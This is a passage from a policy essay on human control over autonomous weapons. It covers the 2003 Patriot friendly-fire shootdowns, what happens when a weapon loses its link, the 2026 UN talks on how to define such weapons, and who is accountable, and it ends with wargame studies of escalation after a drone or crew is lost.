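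In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar case about AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses. Their position paper draws largely on office work and programming, so it is uncertain how far the effect carries over to weapons.

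Intervening is harder when an operator supervises several machines. Cummings and Mitchell found in their drone simulation that operators often didn't notice when a machine needed help, and an operator who misses a request can't exercise judgement over it.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

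### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is one of the best-documented examples of an automated weapon supervised by people. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop", and the system fires only after they authorise it. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", and the system fires unless they stop it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

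The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that the apparent success led the Army to trust the mode too much. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, warned about this in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

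During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on eleven targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and both crew members died. It later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. Between those incidents, SpaceNews reports, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a US jet firing on a Patriot radar, apparently in the same encounter.

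The loss of the F/A-18 is more instructive because the Army had just added a human check. After the Tornado loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

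This check failed on nearly every condition. The officer had very little time, and the evidence of a missile came from the same radar system whose output he needed to check. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so he did not understand what his order would do. He did have the power to stop the attack, since the crew could have aborted the missile in flight.

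An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training, which was mostly routine drills, never covered this. Operators are unlikely to catch a machine's errors if nobody has told them when to doubt it.

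The figure of two in eleven, or 18 percent, is a share of the targets Patriot fired on. It does not measure the risk to a friendly pilot, because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew past safely. Nobody can know how Patriot would have performed in the same war in semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" despite the accidents, but still recommended keeping a person more closely involved in decisions to fire. Both judgements make sense if automatic firing suits ballistic missiles better than aircraft, but a person or machine would first have to tell the two apart.

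This kind of confusion has continued since the Patriot cases. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts that in December 2024 an American ship mistook a Navy Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, and that both crew members ejected safely.

### Why a stop command can fail

The Patriot crew had a working connection to their launchers, but an operator far from a machine has to send the stop command over a link that an opponent may be jamming. The machine's receiver can often detect the jamming, but not whether the operator is sending a stop command.

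Whoever programs how the machine behaves when it loses its link has to choose between two risks. If it halts whenever orders stop, an opponent can disable it with a jammer, but if it carries on, its owner can't recall it.

Designers can let a machine keep acting for a limited time after it loses contact with its owner. Its permission expires T seconds after the last valid signal, and it must then stop. The autopilot software PX4 already supervises outside programs this way. With weapons, T determines both how long jamming must last to stop the machine and how long an owner who loses the link may have to wait for it to stop. At speed v, the machine can travel up to v × T in that time.

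A T of 30 seconds might get a small drone through a patch of jamming, but a long-range drone needs 24 minutes to cross the jammed band along Russia's border. If someone discovers just after it enters the band that its target is a mistake, nobody can call it back until it comes out on the other side, and perhaps not even then. No value of T removes both the risk that jamming stops a drone and the risk that nobody can call it back from a mistaken target.

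The machine can, however, have separate rules for movement and weapons. A drone could keep flying after its permission expires but not release a weapon. This would not limit a reconnaissance drone, and it might let an armed one get home. But a jammer could still defeat an attack under this rule if the drone's only purpose is to crash into a target.

Groups of machines may fail in less orderly ways. In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) warn that a swarm that loses communication might attack its own members or targets nobody chose. They compare it to the elephants of the Persian king Darius, which lost their handlers in battle in 331 BC and lashed out in all directions. They propose detecting when a swarm is breaking down and disengaging its weapons. The detector would have to be on the drones, because it would be needed only when a person could no longer reach them all.

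### Limits that work without a link

When nobody can send a stop command, a person can influence the machine only through limits set before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition of human control includes such limits on tasks, types of target, surroundings, time and movement.

| Limit | What the machine needs | What can defeat it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
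| Time | A clock | Very little | Anything that changes before the time runs out |
| Area | A position fix | False or missing satellite signals | Who is inside the area |
| Type of target | A recognition program | Decoys, mud, bad light | Whether anyone should attack this particular target |
| Detailed orders fixed in advance | All of these, and a way to recognise the situations covered | Situations that nobody foresaw | Whether the orders still make sense |

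A time limit is the most dependable limit because a clock keeps working when signals are jammed, but it can still let a machine travel far. A drone flying at 20 metres a second with ten minutes left can reach anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. Halving the time reduces the area to about 113 square kilometres. Adding an area limit with a radius of 2 kilometres reduces it to about 13 square kilometres, as long as the drone can determine its position. The limits work best together because each makes up for a weakness in another.

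The most ambitious version is the "advance control directive" that *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes for periods when people can't intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments to accept if illness later leaves them unable to choose. A commander would authorise a machine's future actions while there is still time to think.

The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with engineers, lawyers and other experts. They would slow down events too fast for people to follow and speed up those too slow to hold anyone's attention. The signed directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require records for later review. Devitt's less controversial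 examples include robots searching for trapped miners, but the same kind of directive could authorise a weapon to select targets.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have been useful in some cases, but that much evidence suggests they don't improve the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and in ways the document didn't cover. The hope is that machines will be easier to direct in advance, since a commander can restrict them to a few functions and their goals won't change.

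The comparison has a weakness that seems harder to fix. A doctor or relative reading a patient's directive at the bedside can see that the situation has changed, but the machine has to interpret its own directive using the same sensors and software that may be mistaken. The patient also accepts risks to their own body, while the commander accepts them for other people. Devitt replies that commanders also risk blame and lasting moral distress, which is true but does little to protect the people near the target. The directive would still assign responsibility more clearly than a vague order, and commanders might find while writing one that nobody can specify the mission well enough to send the machine. Devitt proposes the directive but reports no trial of it.

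People disagree about whether limits like these amount to human control. Three of the definitions DiNapoli compares require that a person be able to intervene, so these limits would not qualify when the link is down. He considers this requirement too strict, since at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons with some autonomy. His own test is whether a person can understand and shape the outcome, which they could do entirely before launch.

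He has a point, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or so where the gunner aimed it, while a drone that searches for an hour may meet people and vehicles that were not there at launch, and choose among them. A landmine is a closer comparison. A retired Air Force officer quoted in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) points out that a mine can't distinguish friend from foe and is hard to recall once in place. Control before launch seems adequate when little can change between a person's last look and the attack. It gets weaker as that interval grows and the machine has more targets to choose from.

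### Whether war is too fast for human approval

The argument for removing human approval starts with weapons that already leave people almost no time to decide. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator says this is close to the limit of how fast a person can react. If a swarm of drones attacks a base, some could get through while operators approve each target separately. General Dagvin Anderson, the head of US Africa Command, told CBS News that the idea of machines taking over lethal decisions is "ghoulish", but that it would be foolish not to adopt the technology when adversaries will.

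Feldman and colleagues want to keep people involved without slowing the machines. They propose that human operators and AI assistants watch for patterns in how the weapons behave and correct them, as an elephant's handler does, instead of approving each attack. This might reveal a fault that affects many machines, but it would not save the people the weapons attacked before the pattern became visible.

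Speed is a much weaker argument against human approval when the target isn't about to hit anyone. In Morocco, the team cut the process from two or three hours to three minutes with a person still in place. If approval took one of those minutes, removing it would save just one more minute, after the software had already saved about two hours or more. That minute would rarely matter against a bridge, but it could in a duel between artillery units, where whoever fires first may survive.

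People can also have enough time to review each target when there are many. In the war against Iran in 2026, a Pentagon official said under oath that American forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Schogol reports that former commanders described the technology's role mainly as faster analysis. The pace averages one target every 2.9 minutes, but reviewers can work in parallel. If one person spent half an hour on each target, the reviews would take 1,000 hours of work, which would require about eleven people on duty at a time, or 33 across three shifts.

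An army can spare 33 reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven let a unit of 20 people match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, so the reviewers would take up less than 2 percent of the staff saved. The reviewers would need their own sources of information, which might be harder to supply than the people. Waiting for their decisions would also slow strikes on moving targets.

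Mobile missile launchers are the difficult case because they can drive off within half an hour, and a missed one may fire at a city. An army could approve strikes on any launcher within a small area for a short time, and accept that the machine might mistake a fuel lorry for one. Or it could require a person to look at each picture for twenty seconds, and accept that some launchers will escape. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but he would not answer directly when senators asked whether that would always be so.

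## The law on what counts as the weapon and who answers for it

A defence secretary's promise about AI and lethal decisions lasts only until he or a successor changes the policy. A treaty would be harder to undo, but states would first have to agree on what the weapon is. Suppose a model in a data centre picks a lorry out of a drone's video and orders the drone, 600 kilometres away, to attack it. The drone carries a camera and an explosive but relies on the model to identify the lorry. The data centre has no weapons of its own, and its processors may also be doing civilian work. Together they form a machine that chooses and attacks targets, though neither is one alone.

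International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States have not agreed on rules specifically for autonomous weapons, and anyone writing such rules has to define what counts as part of the weapon.

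### A "functionally integrated combination"

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

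The draft leaves out distance, ownership and who built which part. The chair had only just added the word "functionally", according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Without it, "integrated" might have suggested parts bolted into one machine. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), New Zealand's delegate says the important point is that the weapons and components operate together to make the three functions possible. The United States wanted to replace the phrase with "whose integrative functions enable the system to", which South Korea took as a clarification. (The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition, so single words may be wrong.)

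Under either wording, the data centre and the drone are one weapon system while they work together. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s, also formed one weapon system with the missiles it steered, but it would not count as autonomous because officers chose the targets.

It is harder to decide where the combination stops. A navigation satellite and the company that runs the radio link also help the drone reach the lorry. If every contributor counted as a component, weapons would include a great deal of ordinary communications equipment. It seems sensible to include only parts that do some of the identifying, selecting or engaging. This would include the cloud model and exclude the navigation satellite, but the draft doesn't make this distinction.

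The December draft also says that states should operate these weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control" in which a human assesses the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can deactivate or destroy itself. Because of "and/or", a drone that shuts down when its permission expires could comply even if nobody could call it back.

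The draft would also allow an AI staff officer in the middle of the chain. It requires a human to make the legal assessment, but not to approve each attack, and it doesn't limit how many programs may pass the order along.

### What the experts adopted on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for meeting a deadline. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* stresses that the text is not binding.

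According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put an interpretation of the definition on record before the final meeting. Under that interpretation, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and a system's purpose and primary function don't matter. The group had rejected proposals to make them matter. The statement doesn't show whether the final text used "functionally integrated" or the American alternative. The difference is small for a drone and a data centre, since both phrases depend on whether the parts work together.

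The states changed the rest of the text much more. The table combines the earlier drafts with accounts from delegates and from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | By the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can't comply with IHL | States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Paragraph deleted |
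| Design and development | The rules apply at these stages too | References removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Missing in December, back by July | Removed |
| Ethics | States should give it due regard | Removed |
| Scope | All international law, especially IHL | IHL only |
| Limit to military objects | Present in December | Already dropped by July |
| Modified systems | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | No agreement |

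According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained the first deletion a day before the end. He removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block it.

A week later, Austria's delegate was blunter, telling the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the countries that insisted on weaker wording. The American delegate praised the result, particularly the definition and the paragraphs on human control and judgement.

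The most serious loss is probably the paragraph on predictability, which ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called essential in August. The text still prohibits using weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but an army needs to know how a system behaves before it can tell whether the system complies.

### The three arrangements under that definition

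The simplest case is a drone whose every movement comes from a cloud model's output. The drone and the model always operate together, so they are one system. If that system can attack without an operator's intervention, it is a lethal autonomous weapon system, no matter how far the drone is from the model.

A separate platform with its own controller is part of a combination only while the model has access to it. It would be absurd to count every drone with a radio as autonomous just because somebody could connect a model to it. But if a human pilot flies a drone while the model stays connected and unused, the combination can still select and attack a target alone, so on the chair's reading it still counts. By the same logic, a Patriot battery would count even in semi-automatic mode, because its crew could switch it to automatic.

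In the third arrangement, the AI proposes a target and a person operates the weapon. This seems to fall outside the definition, since an operator intervenes in the attack. In AFP's *‘A moral red line’?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the scope of the talks "very narrow" because it omits the use of AI to generate targets. He says American forces attacked up to 1,000 targets a day in the war against Iran. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asks what supervision would keep an operator from approving the machine's recommendations without scrutiny. The ordinary law of war still governs such strikes, but none of the special rules would apply to the software.

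A weapon is not autonomous in the UN sense if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". This exclusion took up much of the September session. It covers a drone that locks on to the lorry its pilot marked, and a long-range drone sent to one refinery. A drone that searches a zone and attacks any missile launcher it finds still counts as autonomous, because people set only the category of target and the machine finds the individual targets.

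A convoy lies between these cases. The chair's example of a specific group is a particular formation that the personnel identified, so an officer could apparently pick out a column of ten lorries and let the drone choose three of them without the drone counting as autonomous. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to identify each lorry. Ireland worried about time, because the officer's judgement about the column gets less reliable the longer the drone flies. If three of the ten lorries leave and an ambulance joins, the column may no longer be the group that the officer identified. Ireland and Germany thought Brazil's proposed wording about the time and circumstances of the attack might help.

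### Two more years, and no promise of a treaty

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their Review Conference, which happens every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch, 2026). On 21 November the states agreed to work for two years on an instrument whose legal force is undecided. The expert group is to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

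The states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The wording matters because a state that agrees to negotiate a treaty concedes that there ought to be one.

The United States opposes binding rules and favours national guidelines. In September its delegate asked for several years of talks, with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. Much technical work remains, but this plan would also delay a treaty.

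Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It says that autonomous weapons have large advantages, that human control over them is important, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. In a much shorter statement in September, China supported the continued development of rules for new technologies and a mandate acceptable to everyone, which commits it to very little.

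In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW members, or 55 percent of the membership, but they cannot impose a treaty because a single objection can block a decision. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. More than twice as many states may have agreed because the wording was broader.

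The Red Cross regretted the outcome in November and still wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It doubts that a machine could reliably spare people who are wounded or surrendering. For other targets, it wants to allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A machine that classified a civilian bus as a target while it carried soldiers in the morning could attack it when it carried schoolchildren in the afternoon.

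Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries with the most machines to regulate. South Africa and India both warned against a parallel process.

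### The Pentagon's directive and the duty to review new weapons

The main existing rule for American forces is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon revised in January 2023 and can revise again. It distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons and prohibits neither, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, though some are exempt, such as supervised weapons that defend ships and bases.

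The directive's semi-autonomous category covers weapons that attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This is close to the UN exclusion. But the directive defines the category by what the weapon is intended to do, whereas the UN chair's reading depends on what it can do, and neither depends on where the processor is. A drone that can find and attack targets on its own, but that the armed forces intend to use only against targets an operator has selected, could be semi-autonomous under the US directive and autonomous under the UN chair's reading.

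Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the experts in March that these reviews are mandatory, because the draft only said that states "should" carry them out. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Türkiye, also not a party, told the group that it would review weapons only according to its own obligations. States carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them.

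Weapons reviews suit a rifle, which is the same ten years after its review. A drone commanded by a cloud model can behave differently overnight if the model is replaced, but its airframe, explosive and serial number stay the same, so an officer who reviews only the drone has nothing new to examine. Suppose the new model is better at finding tanks under camouflage nets but mistakes 20 in every 1,000 civilian lorries for military ones, up from 5 with the old model.

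If the weapon is the combination, the update modifies the weapon. The December draft would have covered this, since it asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. After the September session, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as an unresolved issue. Some observers at the consultations Acheson describes had also pointed out that AI systems change continuously, and wanted new training and technical support with each change.

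The workload is a serious objection to reviewing everything. If one model directs six kinds of platform and its developer updates it monthly, there are 72 new pairings a year. No legal office could give each one the attention it gives a new missile, and most updates might change nothing important. Engineers could run the same test pictures and missions after every update, and lawyers could review only the pairings whose results changed. Directive 3000.09 already requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

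The armed forces also have to know when the model has been updated. A company that serves many customers from the same model may replace it for its own reasons. A contract could require the company to keep the reviewed version running for military use until the new one has passed review. This would delay corrections as well as new faults, but without such a clause the state could end up using a weapon it had not reviewed.

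### Whether a model in the cloud can be part of an autonomous weapon

In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the armed forces unrestricted access to its Claude models, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. One of OpenAI's red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", and OpenAI says it will enforce this partly by keeping its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", meaning computers on the machines.

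Transformer thought OpenAI's limits looked similar to Anthropic's at first and rather thin on inspection. Its account of OpenAI's reasoning can be written in four steps:

1. An autonomous weapon has to make its own decisions in real time.
2. To do this, it needs the deciding model on board, because a weapon that depends on a distant model can't function without its connection.
3. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud.
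4. Therefore, OpenAI's models can't direct an autonomous weapon.

The third step is a promise about deployment, which we can accept for the sake of argument. The first is true of some decisions, since a drone must balance itself and steer its last few metres within fractions of a second. But choosing a target is often slower. A parked lorry will still be there when the order arrives, even if the order comes from a slow language model over a satellite link. If the lorry is moving, a small tracking program on the drone can follow it in the meantime.

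The argument fails at its second step. The cloud model could search the drone's pictures, select the lorry and send the order to attack with no person approving it, while the drone's own software does the flying. The weapon would then need a connection to a program, but not to a human. Even with the model in its data centre, the model and drone together would meet the UN definition of an autonomous weapon, because they can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They would also meet the definition in the Pentagon's directive, because they select and engage targets without further human input once someone has activated them.

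The model doesn't need the link during the attack. It could go through satellite pictures the day before, choose twenty buildings and load their coordinates into twenty drones. This is decision support if a person examines and approves the list. Otherwise the model has chosen the targets, even though the drones fly in radio silence.

OpenAI's argument is strongest along a heavily jammed front, where a cheap drone that depends on a distant model would often be useless. An army there would want the model on board, which OpenAI's condition would rule out. Cloud deployment also lets the developer keep records, block some requests and withdraw access, none of which it could do easily with a copy inside a drone. These safeguards are real, but they allow someone to intervene without requiring it, and withdrawing access won't recall a drone that already has its target.

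A rule that a person must approve each target would fit the red line better than a rule about where the processor is. The agreement also mentions Directive 3000.09, but this adds little because the directive permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions.

The dispute with Anthropic is also about who may set such limits. One argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government should decide how its forces fight within the law, and that a commander can't rely on a supplier who might refuse halfway through a campaign. Anthropic can reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that the developer knows better than the customer where its model is unreliable. Both arguments have some force. The commander's worry is strongest when a company could switch off a model in use, and weaker when both sides agreed on the limits beforehand and the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere.

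A company can object to fully autonomous weapons and still work on drones. Transformer notes that Anthropic and SpaceX each reportedly made a pitch for the Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge. A model could translate a commander's orders for a drone swarm while a person still approved every target. An outsider would find it hard to tell that system from one in which nobody approved the targets.

### Commander, operator, developer and state

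Suppose the drone attacks a farmer's tractor and kills him. The December draft says that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the point about responsibility. But that point doesn't establish which person or institution should answer for the farmer's death.

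| Who | Why they might be responsible | What they could say in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Launched the drone without feasible precautions, or knew that it failed in such conditions | The system had passed its tests |
| Operator | Could see that the target was wrong and didn't stop the attack | There was no time, or the link was down |
| Developer | Sold a model with a fault that proper testing would have revealed | The army used it outside the agreed limits |
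| State | Its armed forces broke the law | It was an honest mistake after reasonable precautions |

Criminal law doesn't fit most of these cases well. A war crime generally requires intent, or in some courts recklessness, and a commander who trusted the test results had neither. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing. But a program can't commit a crime, so this rule applies only if a human subordinate committed one.

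Developers are further from the attack, but they may still have to answer for it. According to a United Nations transcript, Belgium's delegate said in March that developers and manufacturers will be held accountable too, because the private sector owes due diligence. He added that this applies to the AI industry as well as arms makers, and that both commanders and industry are asking for clear rules. He was describing Belgium's expectations and did not cite a case.

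In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible. He wrote that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that if a weapon learns and chooses for itself, its programmer couldn't foresee the choice, its commander didn't make it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

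States can close part of this gap. Under the law of war, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, so a claim against it doesn't depend on finding one guilty officer. Deaths for which no individual is punished are not new. When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, no crew member went to prison, but the United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability. Compensation doesn't assign blame, though, and a state that only has to pay may be slower to change how it fights.

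Sparrow's claim about commanders is the weakest part of the argument. A commander who launches drones with a known error rate can predict roughly how many missions will go wrong, though not which ones. If tests show one wrong target in 20 missions, a commander who orders 40 missions should expect about two wrong targets. Courts can judge the decision to launch as they judge other risky decisions, by asking what the commander knew and whether the military advantage justified the danger to civilians. This works only if someone has measured the error rate under realistic conditions and told the commander, so the more testing states require, the fewer cases there will be in which nobody can be held responsible.

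The remaining problem is a failure that nobody foresaw, with responsibility spread over many people. *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021), an E-International Relations essay on the regulatory debate, argues that states will end up choosing two of those three qualities and are likely to give up accountability. It also applies the debate to systems in which AI supports the mission but a human operates the weapon at the final step, which the UN definition would leave out. The essay's forecast about accountability is a political judgement, but the cuts to the September text are consistent with it.

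A cloud model makes an investigation harder because the evidence is in several places. The company has the model's records, the drone maker has the flight data and the army has the original order. If the company has replaced the model since the attack, the version that selected the tractor may no longer exist. An investigator would need that version, the pictures it received and its instructions. A duty of traceability would have required states to provide for this, but they removed the term from the text. France still lists accountability in practice among the questions to settle.

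When such records are missing, people tend to blame the last person who touched the controls. After the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, for example, the Army board recommended a reprimand. The operator of the drone that killed the farmer approved a target on a screen with no way to find out why the model chose it, and could easily be blamed in the same way.

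## Targets and escalation when machines decide and machines are lost

A government that has just lost a drone has to choose its response within hours or days, while an inquiry into who is to blame can take years. Its choice may determine whether the incident turns into a war. The response depends partly on whether a person or a program decided to act, and partly on whether a crew or only a machine was at the scene. People often treat these as one question, but any combination of answers is possible.

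| | A crew is at the scene | Only a machine is at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | A piloted fighter on patrol | A Reaper that a distant crew flies |
| **A program decides** | A Patriot battery in automatic mode | A drone that searches a zone and attacks what it finds |

Debates about "killer robots" usually concern the bottom right of the table, but most drone incidents that governments have had to respond to belong in the top right. A result about one combination may not apply to the others.

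### RAND's game of machines against machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

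Junichi Fukuda retold the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States hacked a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
2. American and Japanese ships held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on full autonomy. China only watched.
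3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank a Japanese cargo ship with nobody aboard. When uncrewed aircraft came looking for its submarines, it shot them down.
5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew. These were the first deaths.
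6. China fired missiles at both fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued. Wong's team had speculated beforehand about a world where robots destroy each other and nobody cares, but she said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines are at the scene, which was mostly the American and Japanese arrangement, and most likely when machines decide and people are at the scene, which was closer to China's. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

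Fukuda's account supports the finding about speed less than the finding about who was present. The side with mostly human decision-makers took the first step that killed people, and it did so after a series of provocations, not in a split second. A short retelling may leave out some fast exchanges, but the two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about how serious it is to destroy an empty machine, and slower software would not have resolved that disagreement. The Chinese side may have considered the cargo ship and the aircraft low-risk targets, while the other side eventually found the attacks on them intolerable.

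The game also can't show whether machine decision-making or the danger to people led to the result, because China relied more on machines to decide and also had more people in danger. Either difference could explain it. The game didn't make a similar comparison for the other two combinations. RAND calls the work exploratory. It was one game with one group of players, who might have ended the crisis at the second move if someone had proposed talks.

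### What officers do after losing a crew or a drone

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran a better test, in which people made every decision and only one thing changed: whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five, each playing American military planners. An invented country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. For four teams, the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12 whose four crew members all died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

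None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. There are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a dead crew is therefore 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. That is quite strong evidence for so few games, although seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

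The teams that had lost a drone did respond. One moved its flights away from the border, another ordered a show of force, and a third threatened sanctions and a strike if another drone was shot down. They worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. But they also joked about the loss, and one officer said of his team's view, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew talked about recovering the bodies and making sure there were consequences for shooting down Americans. They still tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace to avoid inflaming the crisis further.

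These discussions suggest two reasons for the difference. Officers who lose a drone feel less anger, and they see less need to destroy the weapon that shot it down. The second reason came up more often, which matters because officers could change their minds about that need after losing a tenth drone, even if nobody is angry.

The games varied more than the presence of a crew, though, because the crew died and the MC-12 costs about $17 million, compared with $4 million for the Predator. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American officers helps to separate the effect of the deaths from that of the other differences. He told some officers that the pilot had died and others that he had been rescued or captured. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. Even when the pilot survived, they favoured harsher responses on average than after the loss of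 a drone, so the risk to a pilot's life seems to matter as well as a death.

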